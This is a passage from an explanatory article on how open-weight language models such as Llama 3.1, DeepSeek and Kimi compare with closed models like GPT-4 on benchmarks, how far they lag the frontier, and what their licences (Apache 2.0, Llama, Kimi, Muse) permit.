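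The last two rows compare the same two models, but with different system prompts for GPT-4o. OpenAI got 88.7% with the system prompt it used in ChatGPT, and 87.2% when it told the model only that it was a helpful assistant. On GPQA, the same change lowered GPT-4o's score from 53.6% to 49.9%. Both drops took GPT-4o from above Llama's score to below it.

The choice of GPT-4 version had an even larger effect. Llama led the January 2024 version by 9.3 points on MATH and 9.7 on GPQA. The April version, which had been available for more than three months when Meta released Llama 3.1, scored 73.4% on MATH and 49.3% on GPQA in OpenAI's tests, reducing Llama's leads to 0.4 and 1.8 points. Meta's table also included the newer GPT-4o, OpenAI's best model at the time, but a reader who looked only at the GPT-4 column would have overestimated Llama's advantage.

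Developers who score their own models can choose the prompts, the benchmarks and the competitors. As a precaution, Meta used the higher of its own and the published result for rival models, as it had with Llama 2. It therefore gave the Mistral 7B base model 63.6% on MMLU, although Mistral had reported 60.1%. Outside tests don't fully settle the matter, because outside testers have to choose prompts too. For the April 2024 version of GPT-4, OpenAI reports 86.7% on MMLU, while Epoch AI's *GPT-4 Turbo (Apr 2024)* lists 81%. Scores for the same model can differ by five points, so a two-point lead between models from different companies means little.

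### Test questions in the training text

A model can also score well because its training data included the questions. To check for this, Meta searched Llama 3's training text for eight-token sequences that also appeared in benchmark questions. It counted a question as contaminated if the matching sequences made up more than a certain share of it. Meta then estimated how much contamination had helped by subtracting the model's score on the uncontaminated questions from its score on the whole benchmark.

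The results varied widely. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible ending to a short passage, Meta classed 85% of the questions as contaminated and estimated that this added 14.3 points to the largest model's score. On GSM8K it found 41% contamination but an estimated gain of only 1.3 points, and on MATH it found almost no contamination or gain. On MMLU and HumanEval, two of the most cited benchmarks, the method found so much overlap that Meta could not make a useful estimate. Overlap does not prove that a model has learned the answers, since a question may just quote a well-known text, but it means that nobody can rule this out for Llama's scores on those two benchmarks.

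Meta had measured contamination in Llama 2 with a different method, which did work on MMLU. The 70-billion-parameter model scored 68.0% on clean questions, 78.2% on heavily contaminated ones and 68.9% overall, so contamination added about 0.9 points. That hardly matters for a model 17 points behind GPT-4, but the same effect on Llama 3.1 405B would remove two fifths of its 2.2-point lead over the January 2024 GPT-4. Contamination may have raised GPT-4's score too, but outsiders cannot check this without OpenAI's training data.

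Training on similar questions can also raise scores. When Meta added GSM8K's official training questions to the last stage of pretraining, Llama 3 8B's score on the benchmark rose by 24%, but the 405-billion-parameter model hardly improved. Including such questions can therefore make a small model look much closer to a large one than it is. Meta left them out of that stage for the models it released.

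### An index of many benchmarks

Combining many tests can reduce these problems, as the research group Epoch AI does in its Epoch Capabilities Index, which gives more weight to the most informative benchmarks. Only the differences between scores are meaningful. According to Epoch AI's *Llama 3.1-405B*, Meta's model of that name scores 128, the same as GPT-4o and two points less than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. At its release, it ranked second among the 67 models Epoch AI was tracking, which supports Meta's description of it as "frontier-level".

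Epoch AI's *GPT-4 (Mar 2023)* lists a score of 122 for the original GPT-4, and its *GPT-4 (Jun 2023)* lists 120 for the June 2023 version. The versions of January and April 2024 score 125 and 126. Llama 3.1 405B is therefore clearly GPT-4-class, but other open-weight models reached that level first. Llama 3 70B, which Meta released three months earlier, scores 121, and Alibaba's Qwen2-72B scores 122. Mistral's closed model, Mistral Large, reached 120 in February 2024.

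By then GPT-4 was no longer the best model available. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reported that Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it on the index in February 2024. Matching the original GPT-4 no longer meant reaching the frontier, but in July 2024 Meta could make a reasonable case that it had done both.

### Usefulness in real work

There is much less evidence about real work. Meta came closest with a test in which people compared Llama 3.1 405B with GPT-4o on 2,000 requests that required writing and running code. Llama clearly won on running code and drawing charts, but lost on tasks involving files that users had uploaded. These requests resemble office work more than a multiple-choice exam does, but each was a small, separate task.

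The evaluation group METR times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. For the original GPT-4, this was 5 minutes and 22 seconds. A model could therefore match GPT-4 and still be unable to do most of a programmer's work without help. Epoch AI lists no such figure for Llama 3.1 405B, so its data don't allow a direct comparison.

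The index is only a rough guide. Claude 3 Opus and the April 2024 GPT-4 both score 126 on it, but METR's figures for them were 3 minutes 57 seconds and 6 minutes 34 seconds. Llama 3.1 405B also came close to Claude 3.5 Sonnet on MMLU, at 85% against 87% in Epoch AI's data, but did much worse on practical tasks. It solved 8% of the security challenges in Cybench, while Claude solved 18%. On WeirdML, which requires a model to write working machine-learning programs for unusual problems, Llama scored 21% and Claude 31%. The April 2024 GPT-4 scored 18% on WeirdML, so Llama probably matched GPT-4 on this kind of work, though not the best closed model.

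Public benchmarks may overstate the general ability of open models. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on LessWrong, compared results on public benchmarks with those on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. The gap between open and closed models was almost twice as large on the private benchmarks. Some of that difference may arise because people who run private benchmarks often rent open models from outside hosts, some of which run them badly.

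### GPT-4's level among the open models of 2026

The original GPT-4 now ranks 187th of the 248 models in Epoch AI's index. In a table that runs to June 2026, the Chinese open-weight models GLM-5.2, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro score between 149 and 153, about 30 points above it. That gap is five times the one between the original GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B.

Small models have passed GPT-4 too. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B scores 144, which is 22 points above GPT-4 and 16 above Llama 3.1 405B. About 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters are active for each token, so it uses less than a hundredth of the computation per token that Llama 3.1 405B does. Quantised to 4 bits each, its weights take up about 18 gigabytes and fit in the memory of a good laptop.

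Epoch AI tested the copy that Alibaba hosts, and a quantised copy on a laptop would do somewhat worse. Epoch AI also sometimes recalculates the index, and an earlier version of its *GPT-4 (Mar 2023)* gave GPT-4 126 points instead of 122. Neither effect is likely to close a 22-point gap. The small model may still know fewer facts than GPT-4 did, as Mistral 7B's weaker results on factual knowledge suggest.

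## How far open models trail closed ones

Lag is the time between a closed model reaching a score and an open-weight model reaching it. Anyone who builds on open models is behind the best closed models by roughly that long. In a 2024 report quoted by TIME, Epoch AI's researchers wrote that the lag gives policymakers and AI companies time to assess new capabilities before they appear in models that anyone can download.

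An open model's lag is D − T, where D is the day its weights came out and T is the first day the public could use a closed model that scored at least as high.

### Two figures for Llama 3.1 405B

According to TIME, Epoch AI found that Llama 3.1 405B took about 16 months to match the first version of GPT-4. The machine-learning researcher Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put the same model only 71 days behind.

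The scores that Epoch AI published in October 2025 show how both can be right. GPT-4's June 2023 version scored 122.1, Claude 3 Opus reached 126.8 in early 2024, and GPT-4o, released on 13 May 2024, reached 128.4. Llama 3.1 405B, released on 23 July, scored 128.1. GPT-4o was therefore the first closed model to reach Llama's score, and it had been available for 71 days when Llama came out. Raschka got the same answer using a different index.

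The 16 months run from the release of GPT-4, which Llama had clearly overtaken. That is how long people waited for this downloadable replacement, although Alibaba's Qwen2-72B had reached GPT-4's level a month earlier. A model at Llama's own level had been on sale for 71 days.

*How far behind are open models* distinguishes between forward-looking and backward-looking gaps. A government worried about a new closed model needs the forward-looking gap, which is the time until an open model can do the same, but nobody can measure it until that open model arrives. The backward-looking gap is the time since a closed model first matched what a new open model can do. It can be measured on the day the open model is released, so most published figures are backward-looking.

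When the top score goes unbeaten for a long time, a small difference in an open model's score can greatly change its measured lag. GPT-4 led Epoch AI's index for about a year. An open model released in April 2024 with a score just below GPT-4's would have been 13 months behind, but a score just above GPT-4's would have cut that lag to a few months. According to The Decoder, the lead has changed 17 times since February 2024, and leaders have held it for a median of about seven weeks. Lags measured since then are less sensitive to a point or two.

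### From 64 days to six months

Raschka used the Progress Index of Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models. Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* describes the index as an estimate based on item response theory, a method from the study of exams. The method chooses a difficulty for each test and an ability for each model so that together they predict the model's score. The index can therefore compare a model from 2023 with one from 2026 even if they never took the same test, as long as enough models in between took both old and new tests.

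Raschka named the matching closed model for the last two rows of the table below. For the others, the release dates identify it.

| Open model | Weights released | Lag at release | Closed model already at that level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 23 July 2024 | 71 days | GPT-4o |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 January 2025 | 130 days | o1-preview |
| Kimi K3 | 27 July 2026 | 95 days | GPT-5.5 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 4 November 2026 | 64 days | Claude Fable 5.1 |
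| Amazon Ergo | 1 December 2026 | 175 days | Claude Fable 5 |

These figures show no steady trend. They also measure each open model's lag at release, when it is smallest. The lag then grows by a day every day until a better open model comes out. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind at release and 93 days behind on 3 December, when it was still the best open model.

Epoch AI avoids this problem by calculating the lag for every day in a period and averaging the results. From 1 January to 28 May 2026, the average was four months, or 8 points on its index. When Epoch launched the index, 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the task length that METR measures. By that rule of thumb, the best closed models could handle tasks about three times as long as the best open ones.

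Epoch AI's estimate of an average four-month lag depends on a generous definition of catching up. Epoch redraws its benchmark scores at random many times and recalculates the index each time. It counts an open model as level with a closed one if the open model scores higher in at least 5% of the redraws. If the open model must have the higher score outright, the average lag rises to six months.

Epoch AI's earlier estimates varied even more. In November 2024, it estimated that open models were about a year behind, based on individual benchmarks and training computation. In October 2025, it used its index and found that they had trailed by an average of three months since January 2023. The periods overlap, so much of the difference between the estimates must come from the method.

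Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, worked from METR's task lengths instead. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that the best closed models can do tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open ones, and that the closed models' task length doubles every 5.5 months. The lag is the time closed models need to grow by that ratio:

5.5 months × log₂(1.74) = 4.4 months

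Mozilla's similar estimate supports Epoch AI's finding of a four-month lag, though the calculation is simplified. Mozilla also estimated that the length of tasks open models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, faster than for closed models. If both rates held, open models would catch up in about 11 months.

### The forecast for 3 December 2026

A similar forecast has already failed. In June 2026, the engineer Dborin plotted the lag on Artificial Analysis's main index, the Intelligence Index, in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (2026). The lag had been shrinking since the summer of 2024, and a straight line through the points reached zero on 3 December. On that day, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days.

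Dborin, a founder of the AI company Doubleword, had not believed the forecast either. He repeated the calculation for 18 of Artificial Analysis's measures and found that the average lag had stayed almost flat, at just under five months. In coding, open models had gone from 15 months behind to one or two, but on most other tests they had fallen somewhat further behind. Progress in coding clearly accounted for much of the apparent convergence, even though the 18 measures are not independent, since four are composites.

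The result also depends on the choice of index. *How far do open weights trail the frontier*, a forum post from the same month, repeated the exercise with Epoch AI's index and got a different curve, without the sudden drop at the end. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, applied one version of the Intelligence Index to every model and put the Chinese model GLM-5.2 3.4 months behind. That version consists of hard recent tests on which all 2023 models score close to the bottom, so it ranks them unreliably and is a poor measure of lags in the early years.

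In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, published by the research firm SemiAnalysis, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue against drawing a single trend line through the whole period. They argue that designers build each benchmark to separate the models of their own time, and that it stops being informative once developers have trained their models to do well on it. They divide the history of language models into eras of early scaling, reasoning and agentic work, where models carry out long tasks with tools. At the start of each era, a closed developer jumps ahead, and then others work out how it did so and catch up. Using a separate set of benchmarks for each era, Cloutier and colleagues found that open models took half as long as in the previous era to match the first closed model.

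*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) partly answers this objection with a statistical method that puts models and tests from different years on one scale, without assuming anything about how fast models improve. But the scale still treats ability as a single quantity, so it can't show whether the move from exam questions to agentic work changed which abilities matter. Three eras also give only two comparisons between successive catch-up times, which is weak evidence of a trend.

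### What lag leaves out

Published estimates measure the lag from the day a closed model becomes public, although its developer has had it for longer. Raschka and Epoch AI both note that developers of closed models may also have stronger ones that they have not released. Open models are therefore probably further behind the best model in existence than these estimates suggest.

Developers can also tune their models to well-known tests. *How far behind are open models* used 17 benchmarks, eight of them private. It found that, as of May 2026, open models trailed closed ones by four to six months on the public benchmarks and eight to ten on the private ones. Its authors suspect that the lag in real work is larger still, because big closed developers have more business customers and learn from how those customers use their models.

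The lags in this analysis are longer than Raschka's partly because it measures them differently. It sets thresholds on each benchmark, usually every five percentage points, and measures the time between the first closed model crossing a threshold and the first open model doing so. An open model that makes a big jump can cross several thresholds at once, including some that closed models crossed long before. For instance, if no open model had matched GPT-4 before Llama 3.1 405B, Llama would have produced a lag of 16 months as well as one of 71 days. By this method the gap was smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1, even though Raschka's lag for R1 is nearly twice his lag for Llama.

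The gap also depends on the task. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, argued that treating it as a single distance hides which skills open models have acquired. Mozilla reported, for example, that Kimi K3 took first place in a public comparison of website code and came within half a point of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work. On a test of professional office work, Artificial Analysis (2026) rated Kimi K3 at 1,668 and Claude Fable 5 at 1,760, a difference at which Fable 5 would be expected to win about 63% of direct comparisons. Epoch AI's lags for particular skills are also longer than its general average, at about seven months for reasoning about photos of furniture assembly and six to seven months for cyber capability.

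The calculation ignores speed. On a set of long office tasks, Artificial Analysis found that Kimi K3 took about 2.5 times as long per task as Fable 5, partly because it needed 83 rounds of work on average. A user waiting for the result would notice the extra time more than a difference of a few points on an index.

### The open leaders after Llama 3

Llama 3.1 405B was the strongest open model for only a few months. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, which scored 4 points higher on Epoch AI's index. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used about an eleventh as much computation to train it as Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B.

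DeepSeek-R1 followed on 20 January 2025. It was a reasoning model, trained to work through a problem at length before answering, an approach OpenAI had introduced with o1-preview four months earlier. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* called R1 the first really capable open reasoning model but found that it had not fully caught up on WeirdML's unfamiliar programming tasks. Cloutier and colleagues wrote, with some exaggeration, that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work.

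Meta released Llama 4 on 5 April 2025. Its Maverick model scored 133.5 on Epoch AI's index, behind the best open model, an update of DeepSeek-V3 that had come out twelve days earlier and scored 136.2. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Meta reportedly discussed dropping Behemoth, the largest Llama 4 model, in favour of a closed one. A year after Llama 4, Meta released Muse Spark, a closed model.

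Chinese companies led among open models from then on. Alibaba's Qwen3 235B scored 146 on Epoch AI's index in July 2025, ahead of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, released the following month. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 reached 148 in January 2026. Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, reached 150 with GLM-5.1 on 7 April, and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 reached 152 on 20 April. Differences of a point or two are well within the index's margin of error, so the exact order is uncertain.

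Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K2.6* (2026) gave the model 54 points on the Intelligence Index, three behind the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which scored 60 and doubled the gap to six points. In July, Kimi K3 scored 57 and ranked third overall, behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Lambert judged that no open model had come so close to the frontier since R1.

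American companies returned to competing in open models in October. Lambert (2026) wrote in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* that without that month's releases, more than 20 Chinese open models would have been better than the best Western one. Meta released Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters, 42 billion of them active. Lambert ranked it above GLM-5.2 but below GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3. He estimated that Muse Spark Open and Beam, the first model from the American start-up Reflection, had roughly halved the gap between American and Chinese open models. Meta kept its strongest new models, the Muse Wonder series, closed.

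Mistral announced Mistral Large 4 in the same week and released the weights later that month. Raschka lists uneven scores for it on the current Intelligence Index, with 40.6 out of 100 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding and 13.0 for science. Moonshot retook the lead among open models with Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. On 1 December, Amazon's Ergo became the best American open model, about three months behind Kimi K3.1 Pro on Raschka's measure.

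### Why catching up costs less

Most of these companies have far less computing power than their closed rivals. According to *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computation in 2025 as the Chinese developers Zhipu and MiniMax combined. Followers can still stay within a few months of the leaders because they don't have to repeat the leaders' failed experiments.

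A company that releases a new kind of model shows everyone that it can be built. Several developers released reasoning models within months of o1-preview, some of them trained with much less computation. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train and guesses that o1 took about ten times as many. But copying takes time, because a follower has to work out which details matter and then train its own model, which might take three months while the leaders keep improving. Leaders can also learn from followers, especially when the followers publish their models.

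Distillation is a more direct way to catch up. Meta used it to train smaller Llama models on the replies of larger ones. A follower can do something similar with a rival's closed model by sending it many prompts through its API and using the replies as training examples. The follower doesn't need the model's weights or to know how the rival trained it.

DeepSeek used R1's outputs to train some of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. The 32-billion-parameter version scored 94.3% on MATH, close to R1's 97.3%, but only 62.1% on GPQA, where R1 scored 71.5%. The 1.5-billion-parameter version scored 83.9% on MATH but only 33.8% on GPQA, not far above guessing. Mathematical reasoning evidently transfers to a small model more easily than scientific knowledge does.

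Anthropic has accused MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot of distilling its models, which means training their own models on the output. About 4 billion tokens of output are enough for this, and MiniMax may have obtained around 100 billion from Claude. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that distillation can reduce the computation a follower needs several times over, but probably not tenfold. Distilled models also tend to do better on benchmarks than in general use, and a developer usually still has to let its own model learn by trial and error to build strong reasoning. A company can also prevent followers from distilling its best model by withholding it from the public.

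Observers disagree about how much distillation contributed to Kimi K3. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5 and of using banned Nvidia chips in Thailand (Stan, *White House*, The Next Web, 2026). Lambert had argued days earlier that distillation from American models played at most a small part. He credited Moonshot's own engineering, including design changes that the company says made training about 2.5 times as efficient as for Kimi K2. He also thought that catching up is cheaper than trying to invent the next approach.

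Fable 5 became public on 9 June, 37 days before Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, by Raschka's count. Moonshot therefore had enough time to use Fable 5's replies in post-training, but hardly enough for them to influence the pretraining of a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. It could have used outputs from older Claude models for much longer.

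## What "open" means and what the licences allow

Anyone can download Mistral 7B, Llama 2 or Kimi K3, but their licences allow different uses. A small company may build a product on any of the three without paying for the model. A cloud company the size of Google may do the same with Mistral 7B, but needs separate permission from Meta to build on Llama 2 and from Moonshot to build on Kimi K3. Meta nevertheless called Llama 2 "open source", which started a dispute that lasted for years.

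### Open weights and open source

The term "open source" comes from software. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), an American non-profit, has maintained a ten-point definition of it since 1998. A program qualifies only if anyone may use, change and redistribute it and can get its source code, the text that programmers write and edit. Two of the points forbid discrimination against persons or groups and against fields of endeavour, meaning kinds of use. A licence that excludes large companies or military users therefore does not meet the definition.

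This definition is hard to apply to language models, because nobody writes the weights by hand, and the weights alone are not enough to rebuild the model. After a long public consultation, the OSI published a separate Open Source AI Definition on 28 October 2024. It requires that anyone may use the system for any purpose without asking permission, study how it works, modify it and share it. The developer must also publish the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent" system. That information includes where the data came from, how the developer selected and filtered it, and where others can find or buy the parts that are available.

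The OSI did not require developers to publish the training data itself, partly because they cannot lawfully share some of it, such as medical records. Some free-software advocates, including the Software Freedom Conservancy, objected that nobody can fully study a model without its data. They have a point, since a description of private data might help someone build a similar model but would not let them check what the original was trained on. Still, the OSI requires much more than Meta published with Llama or Mistral published with Mistral 7B.

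| Model | Downloadable weights | Open-source licence for the weights | Training code and data information |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mistral 7B | Yes | Yes | No |
| Llama 2 | Yes | No | No |
| GPT-4 | No | No | No |

OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, is one of the few models that passed when the OSI tested its AI definition. In August 2026 Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none supplied the data information this definition requires, though Mozilla printed the ten points of the older software definition next to the finding. The finding covers only notable releases, and Mozilla itself describes a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model and released its weights, data and training code. Commercial developers could do the same, but they would reveal their methods to competitors, and a detailed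 list of sources might help copyright holders sue them.

The OSI's dispute with Meta began before the OSI had defined open-source AI. Two days after Meta released Llama 2, Stefano Maffulli, then the OSI's executive director, welcomed the wider access but wrote that the licence was not open source, because it excluded some commercial users and forbade some purposes. Meta kept using the term, and when it released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, Zuckerberg published an open letter titled "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward". After the OSI published its AI definition that October, Meta replied that there was no single definition of open-source AI and that older definitions did not capture the complexity of current models.

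Meta's reply is reasonable on training data, since the OSI had only just set that requirement and experts disagreed about it. But it does not answer Maffulli's objection, because the rules against excluding users and purposes had applied to software for 25 years and are no harder to apply to model weights. Whether a model counts as open source also matters legally, because the EU's AI Act exempts some open-source models from part of its requirements.

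Meta has since become more careful with the term. It called its largest downloadable model "open-weight" in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). Two months earlier, it had released Muse Glimmer, a smaller model with 30 billion parameters. Hugging Face (2026), which runs the main website for sharing models, reported that Muse Glimmer has the same Apache 2.0 licence as Mistral 7B. In *Meta’s Bold Open-Weight Bet Is Meant to Muse Developers*, Saini (2026) reported that Amanda Brock, the head of the industry body OpenUK, called this a true open-source licence without commercial restrictions. Brock added that the model was still not fully open source, because Meta had released only the weights and not the training data and code.

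### Apache 2.0 and Mistral 7B

The Apache Software Foundation wrote the Apache 2.0 licence for ordinary software in 2004. The licence gives everyone a free, worldwide and permanent right to copy, change, publish and distribute the work, and to license it to others. Because Mistral 7B uses this licence, a company can fine-tune the model and keep the result secret, sell it, or publish it under stricter terms of its own.

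The licence also covers patents, because someone with copyright permission to copy a program could still infringe a patent that its publisher holds. Under Apache 2.0, Mistral lets users use any of its patents that they would necessarily infringe by using what it contributed. It cannot do this for patents that belong to others. A user who sues anyone for patent infringement, claiming that the model infringes the user's own patent, loses this patent permission. This discourages companies from using a shared work while suing others over it.

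The main conditions apply only to people who pass the work on. They must include a copy of the licence, mark the files they changed and keep the existing copyright and attribution notices. A company that runs Mistral 7B on its own servers and sells only the replies distributes no files, so it has none of these duties. Users get no right to Mistral's trademarks and no warranty that the model works.

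Mistral AI was nearly right when it told users that they could use Mistral 7B "without restrictions", because the licence has no list of forbidden purposes and no rules about the model's output. Using the model for fraud is still illegal, but it does not breach the licence.

### The Llama 2 licence

Meta wrote its own licence for Llama 2, the Llama 2 Community License. It too gives users a free, worldwide right to use, copy, change and distribute the model, and they own the changes they make. But users cannot transfer this right, and if they break the terms, Meta can end it and they must then delete the model.

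The best-known clause in Llama 2's licence requires a company to get a separate licence from Meta if its products and services, together with those of its affiliates, had more than 700 million monthly active users in the calendar month before the model's release. Meta may refuse for any reason, and the company has no rights to the model until Meta agrees. The count includes users of products that have nothing to do with AI. The clause exempts a company that only receives Llama 2 inside a finished product from another licensee.

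Meta released Llama 2 on 18 July 2023, so the limit applies to the number of users a company had in June 2023. A company that was below the limit then can grow past 700 million users without losing its rights to Llama 2. But Meta has set a new date with every version. The *Llama 3.2 Community License*, for example, applies the same limit "on the Llama 3.2 version release date", which was in September 2024. The clause affects only a handful of technology companies, most of which compete with Meta.

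The acceptable use policy applies to everyone else. It forbids illegal uses such as terrorism, child exploitation, writing malicious software and practising medicine or law without a licence. It also forbids some uses that are legal in many places, including military work, espionage, the nuclear industry and the operation of critical infrastructure or heavy machinery. Users may not deceive people with the model through fraud, disinformation or spam, or pass off its output as human writing. They must also tell their customers about any known dangers of their AI system.

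The licence makes the policy binding by referring to a separate page on Meta's website. This leaves some doubt about whether a later edit to that page would bind someone who had already downloaded the model.

Another clause bans using Llama 2 or its output to improve any large language model other than Llama 2 and its derivatives. Others could therefore distil one Llama 2 model into another, as Meta had done, but could not distil Llama 2 into a competing model.

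Two further clauses protect Meta in court. A user who sues Meta or anyone else, claiming that Llama 2 or its output infringes the user's rights, loses the whole licence. For example, a newspaper that used the model in its office and sued Meta for copying its articles into it would have to stop using Llama 2. Apache 2.0 is milder, withdrawing only the patent permission and only in response to patent claims. Users also promise to cover Meta's costs if a third party brings a claim against Meta over their use of the model.

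### From Llama 3 to Llama 4

Meta kept the size limit and the use policy in its later Llama licences, and mostly changed the rules about names, output and location.

Llama 3's licence, released in April 2024, newly required anyone who distributed the model or offered a product that used it to display "Built with Meta Llama 3" on a website, in the product or in its documentation. Anyone who used Llama 3 to make another AI model and released it had to begin that model's name with "Llama 3". The licence still banned using Llama 3 or its output to improve other language models, except for Llama 3's own derivatives. Read literally, this ban applied to using Llama 3's output to improve Llama 2.

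Three months later, in the licence for Llama 3.1, Meta dropped the ban and shortened the label to "Built with Llama". It also extended the naming rule to models trained on Llama's output. A company could now use Llama 3.1 405B to write training examples for a model of its own design, but it had to begin the model's name with "Llama" if it released the model. The rule doesn't apply to unreleased models.

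Meta's use policy for Llama 3.2, rather than the main licence, withholds all rights to the multimodal models, which process images as well as text, from people who live in the European Union and companies with their principal place of business there. This new restriction does not apply to end users of products that contain these models. Meta had said in July 2024 that it would hold back its multimodal models because European regulation was unpredictable.

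For Llama 3.2, the restriction covered the two larger models but not the two small text-only ones. It matters much more for Llama 4, released in April 2025, because both models Meta published, Scout and Maverick, process images. Companies based in the EU therefore have no right to run either model, even for text.

### Mistral's research licences

Mistral has used stricter terms than Meta for some of its larger models. In May 2024 it released Codestral, a programming model with 22 billion parameters, under the Mistral AI Non-Production License. Companies could test the model and develop with it, but not use it in live services, commercial operations or their employees' ordinary work.

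On 24 July 2024, the day after Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, Mistral published the weights of Mistral Large 2, with 123 billion parameters, under the Mistral Research License. The licence allows only non-commercial research. It rules out use by a company's employees in their daily tasks, and even a trial or proof of concept if the company hopes to make money from the result. The restrictions also cover the model's output, so a company can't have a university researcher run the model and put the answers into a product. Businesses had to buy a commercial licence to run Mistral Large 2 on their own machines.

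Anyone could download Mistral Large 2, but most businesses had fewer rights to it than to Llama 3.1. In January 2025 Mistral announced that it would gradually move away from its research licence and return to Apache 2.0 for its general-purpose models.

In 2024 Mistral gave away its small models and charged businesses for its large ones. Meta did something similar in 2026 with Muse Glimmer and Muse Spark Open. They probably did this because the largest models cost the most to train and are the easiest to sell.

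### Kimi, Muse and the companies that host models

Moonshot and Meta have recently aimed their licence restrictions at hosts, which run open-weight models on their own machines and sell access. A host competes with the developer's paid service and can charge less because it did not pay for the training.

Moonshot began with a mild condition. It released Kimi K2 in July 2025 under the MIT licence, a short open-source licence that requires little more than keeping the copyright notice, but added one clause (Moonshot AI, 2025). Any commercial product that uses the model and has more than 100 million monthly active users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue must display "Kimi K2" prominently on its user interface. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, called the resulting licence a "janky modified version of the MIT license".

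The Kimi K3 licence of July 2026 keeps the display rule and adds a much stricter one. A company that sells access to AI models as a service and has revenue above $20 million "over any consecutive 12 months" needs a separate agreement with Moonshot AI before any commercial use of Kimi K3. The limit applies to all revenue of the company and its affiliates, not just revenue from Kimi. Unlike Meta's 700-million-user limit, it isn't tested on a fixed date, so a small host can start without an agreement and need one a year later. Interconnected's *Kimi's tightrope* called the threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models already exceeds it.

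Meta released Muse Spark Open in October 2026 under a new Muse Model License. Meta described it as having "limited commercial terms, which allow many developers to use the model for free". *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work* (Riley, 2026) reports that developers pay nothing to adapt the model or include it in their own software, but must show the label "Built with Muse Spark Open". The licence forbids military use and use in critical infrastructure, as Llama 2's did.

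Accounts of the revenue limit in the Muse licence differ. Riley reported that a company selling the model as a hosted service needs an agreement with Meta once its gross revenue passes $20 million over 12 months. Lambert gave the limit as $20 million a month across the company's entire business, or $240 million a year. Riley's version is more likely, because it matches the hosting clause Moonshot had introduced three months earlier, while Lambert's monthly figure resembles the one in Moonshot's display rule. But this evidence is only indirect, so neither summary is reliable enough for a host with revenue between the two limits.

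Lambert explained that developers set such limits so they can negotiate a share of the revenue from hosting. Under the Llama licences, a medium-sized host could sell access to the model without owing Meta anything. The newer terms let Moonshot and Meta charge hosts, while most other users still pay nothing.

| Model | Who needs a separate agreement | Label or name |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Nobody | None |
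| Llama 2 | Companies with over 700 million monthly users in June 2023 | None beyond a notice in distributed copies |
| Llama 3.1 | Companies with over 700 million monthly users in June 2024 | "Built with Llama", and "Llama" at the start of new models' names |
| Mistral Large 2 | Anyone who wants to use it commercially | None for most users |
| Kimi K3 | Hosts with over $20 million in revenue in any 12 months | "Kimi K3" in very large products |
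| Muse Spark Open | Hosts with over $20 million in revenue (accounts differ on the period) | "Built with Muse Spark Open" |

### Four cases

Suppose a start-up with ten employees fine-tunes a model to answer customers' questions for online shops. Mistral 7B's licence requires almost nothing of the start-up, because it runs the model itself and distributes no files. With Llama 2 it has to follow the use policy, and with Llama 3.1 it also has to put "Built with Llama" on its website or in its documentation. If it publishes its fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1, the name has to begin with "Llama". Mistral Large 2 would require a paid licence from the start, even for a trial meant to win customers.

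Kimi K3 would also be free for this start-up, because the start-up sells customer service rather than access to the model. That could change if it offered other companies an API to its version of the model. It would then look much like a host, and would need an agreement with Moonshot once its revenue passed $20 million in a 12-month period.

Whether a social media platform with 800 million monthly users needs Meta's permission to use a Llama model depends on when it grew. Suppose it had 650 million users in June 2023, 690 million in June 2024 and 800 million in March 2025. It could use Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 under the ordinary terms, and would keep those rights as it grew. But Meta released Llama 4 on 5 April 2025, so the March figure would apply and the platform would need permission to use that model. If Meta refused, the platform could keep using the older models or switch to one with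 an Apache licence.

Under Kimi K3's licence, the same platform would not need permission just because of its size. It would have to display the model's name if it used Kimi K3 in its main app, but not if it used the model only in a separate product with five million users and little revenue, because Moonshot's display rule counts the product's users, not the whole company's.

A laboratory that wants to train its own model on another model's output has to check both the other model's version and where it gets the output. The Llama 2 and Llama 3 licences allow this only for training a model from the same family. Llama 3.1's licence allows it for other models, provided that the name of any released model starts with "Llama", which a laboratory with an established brand may find unacceptable. Mistral 7B's licence sets no conditions on such training. Lambert wrote that Muse Spark Open's licence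 terms extend to the model's output, which makes it legally unclear whether people can safely use the model to generate training data.

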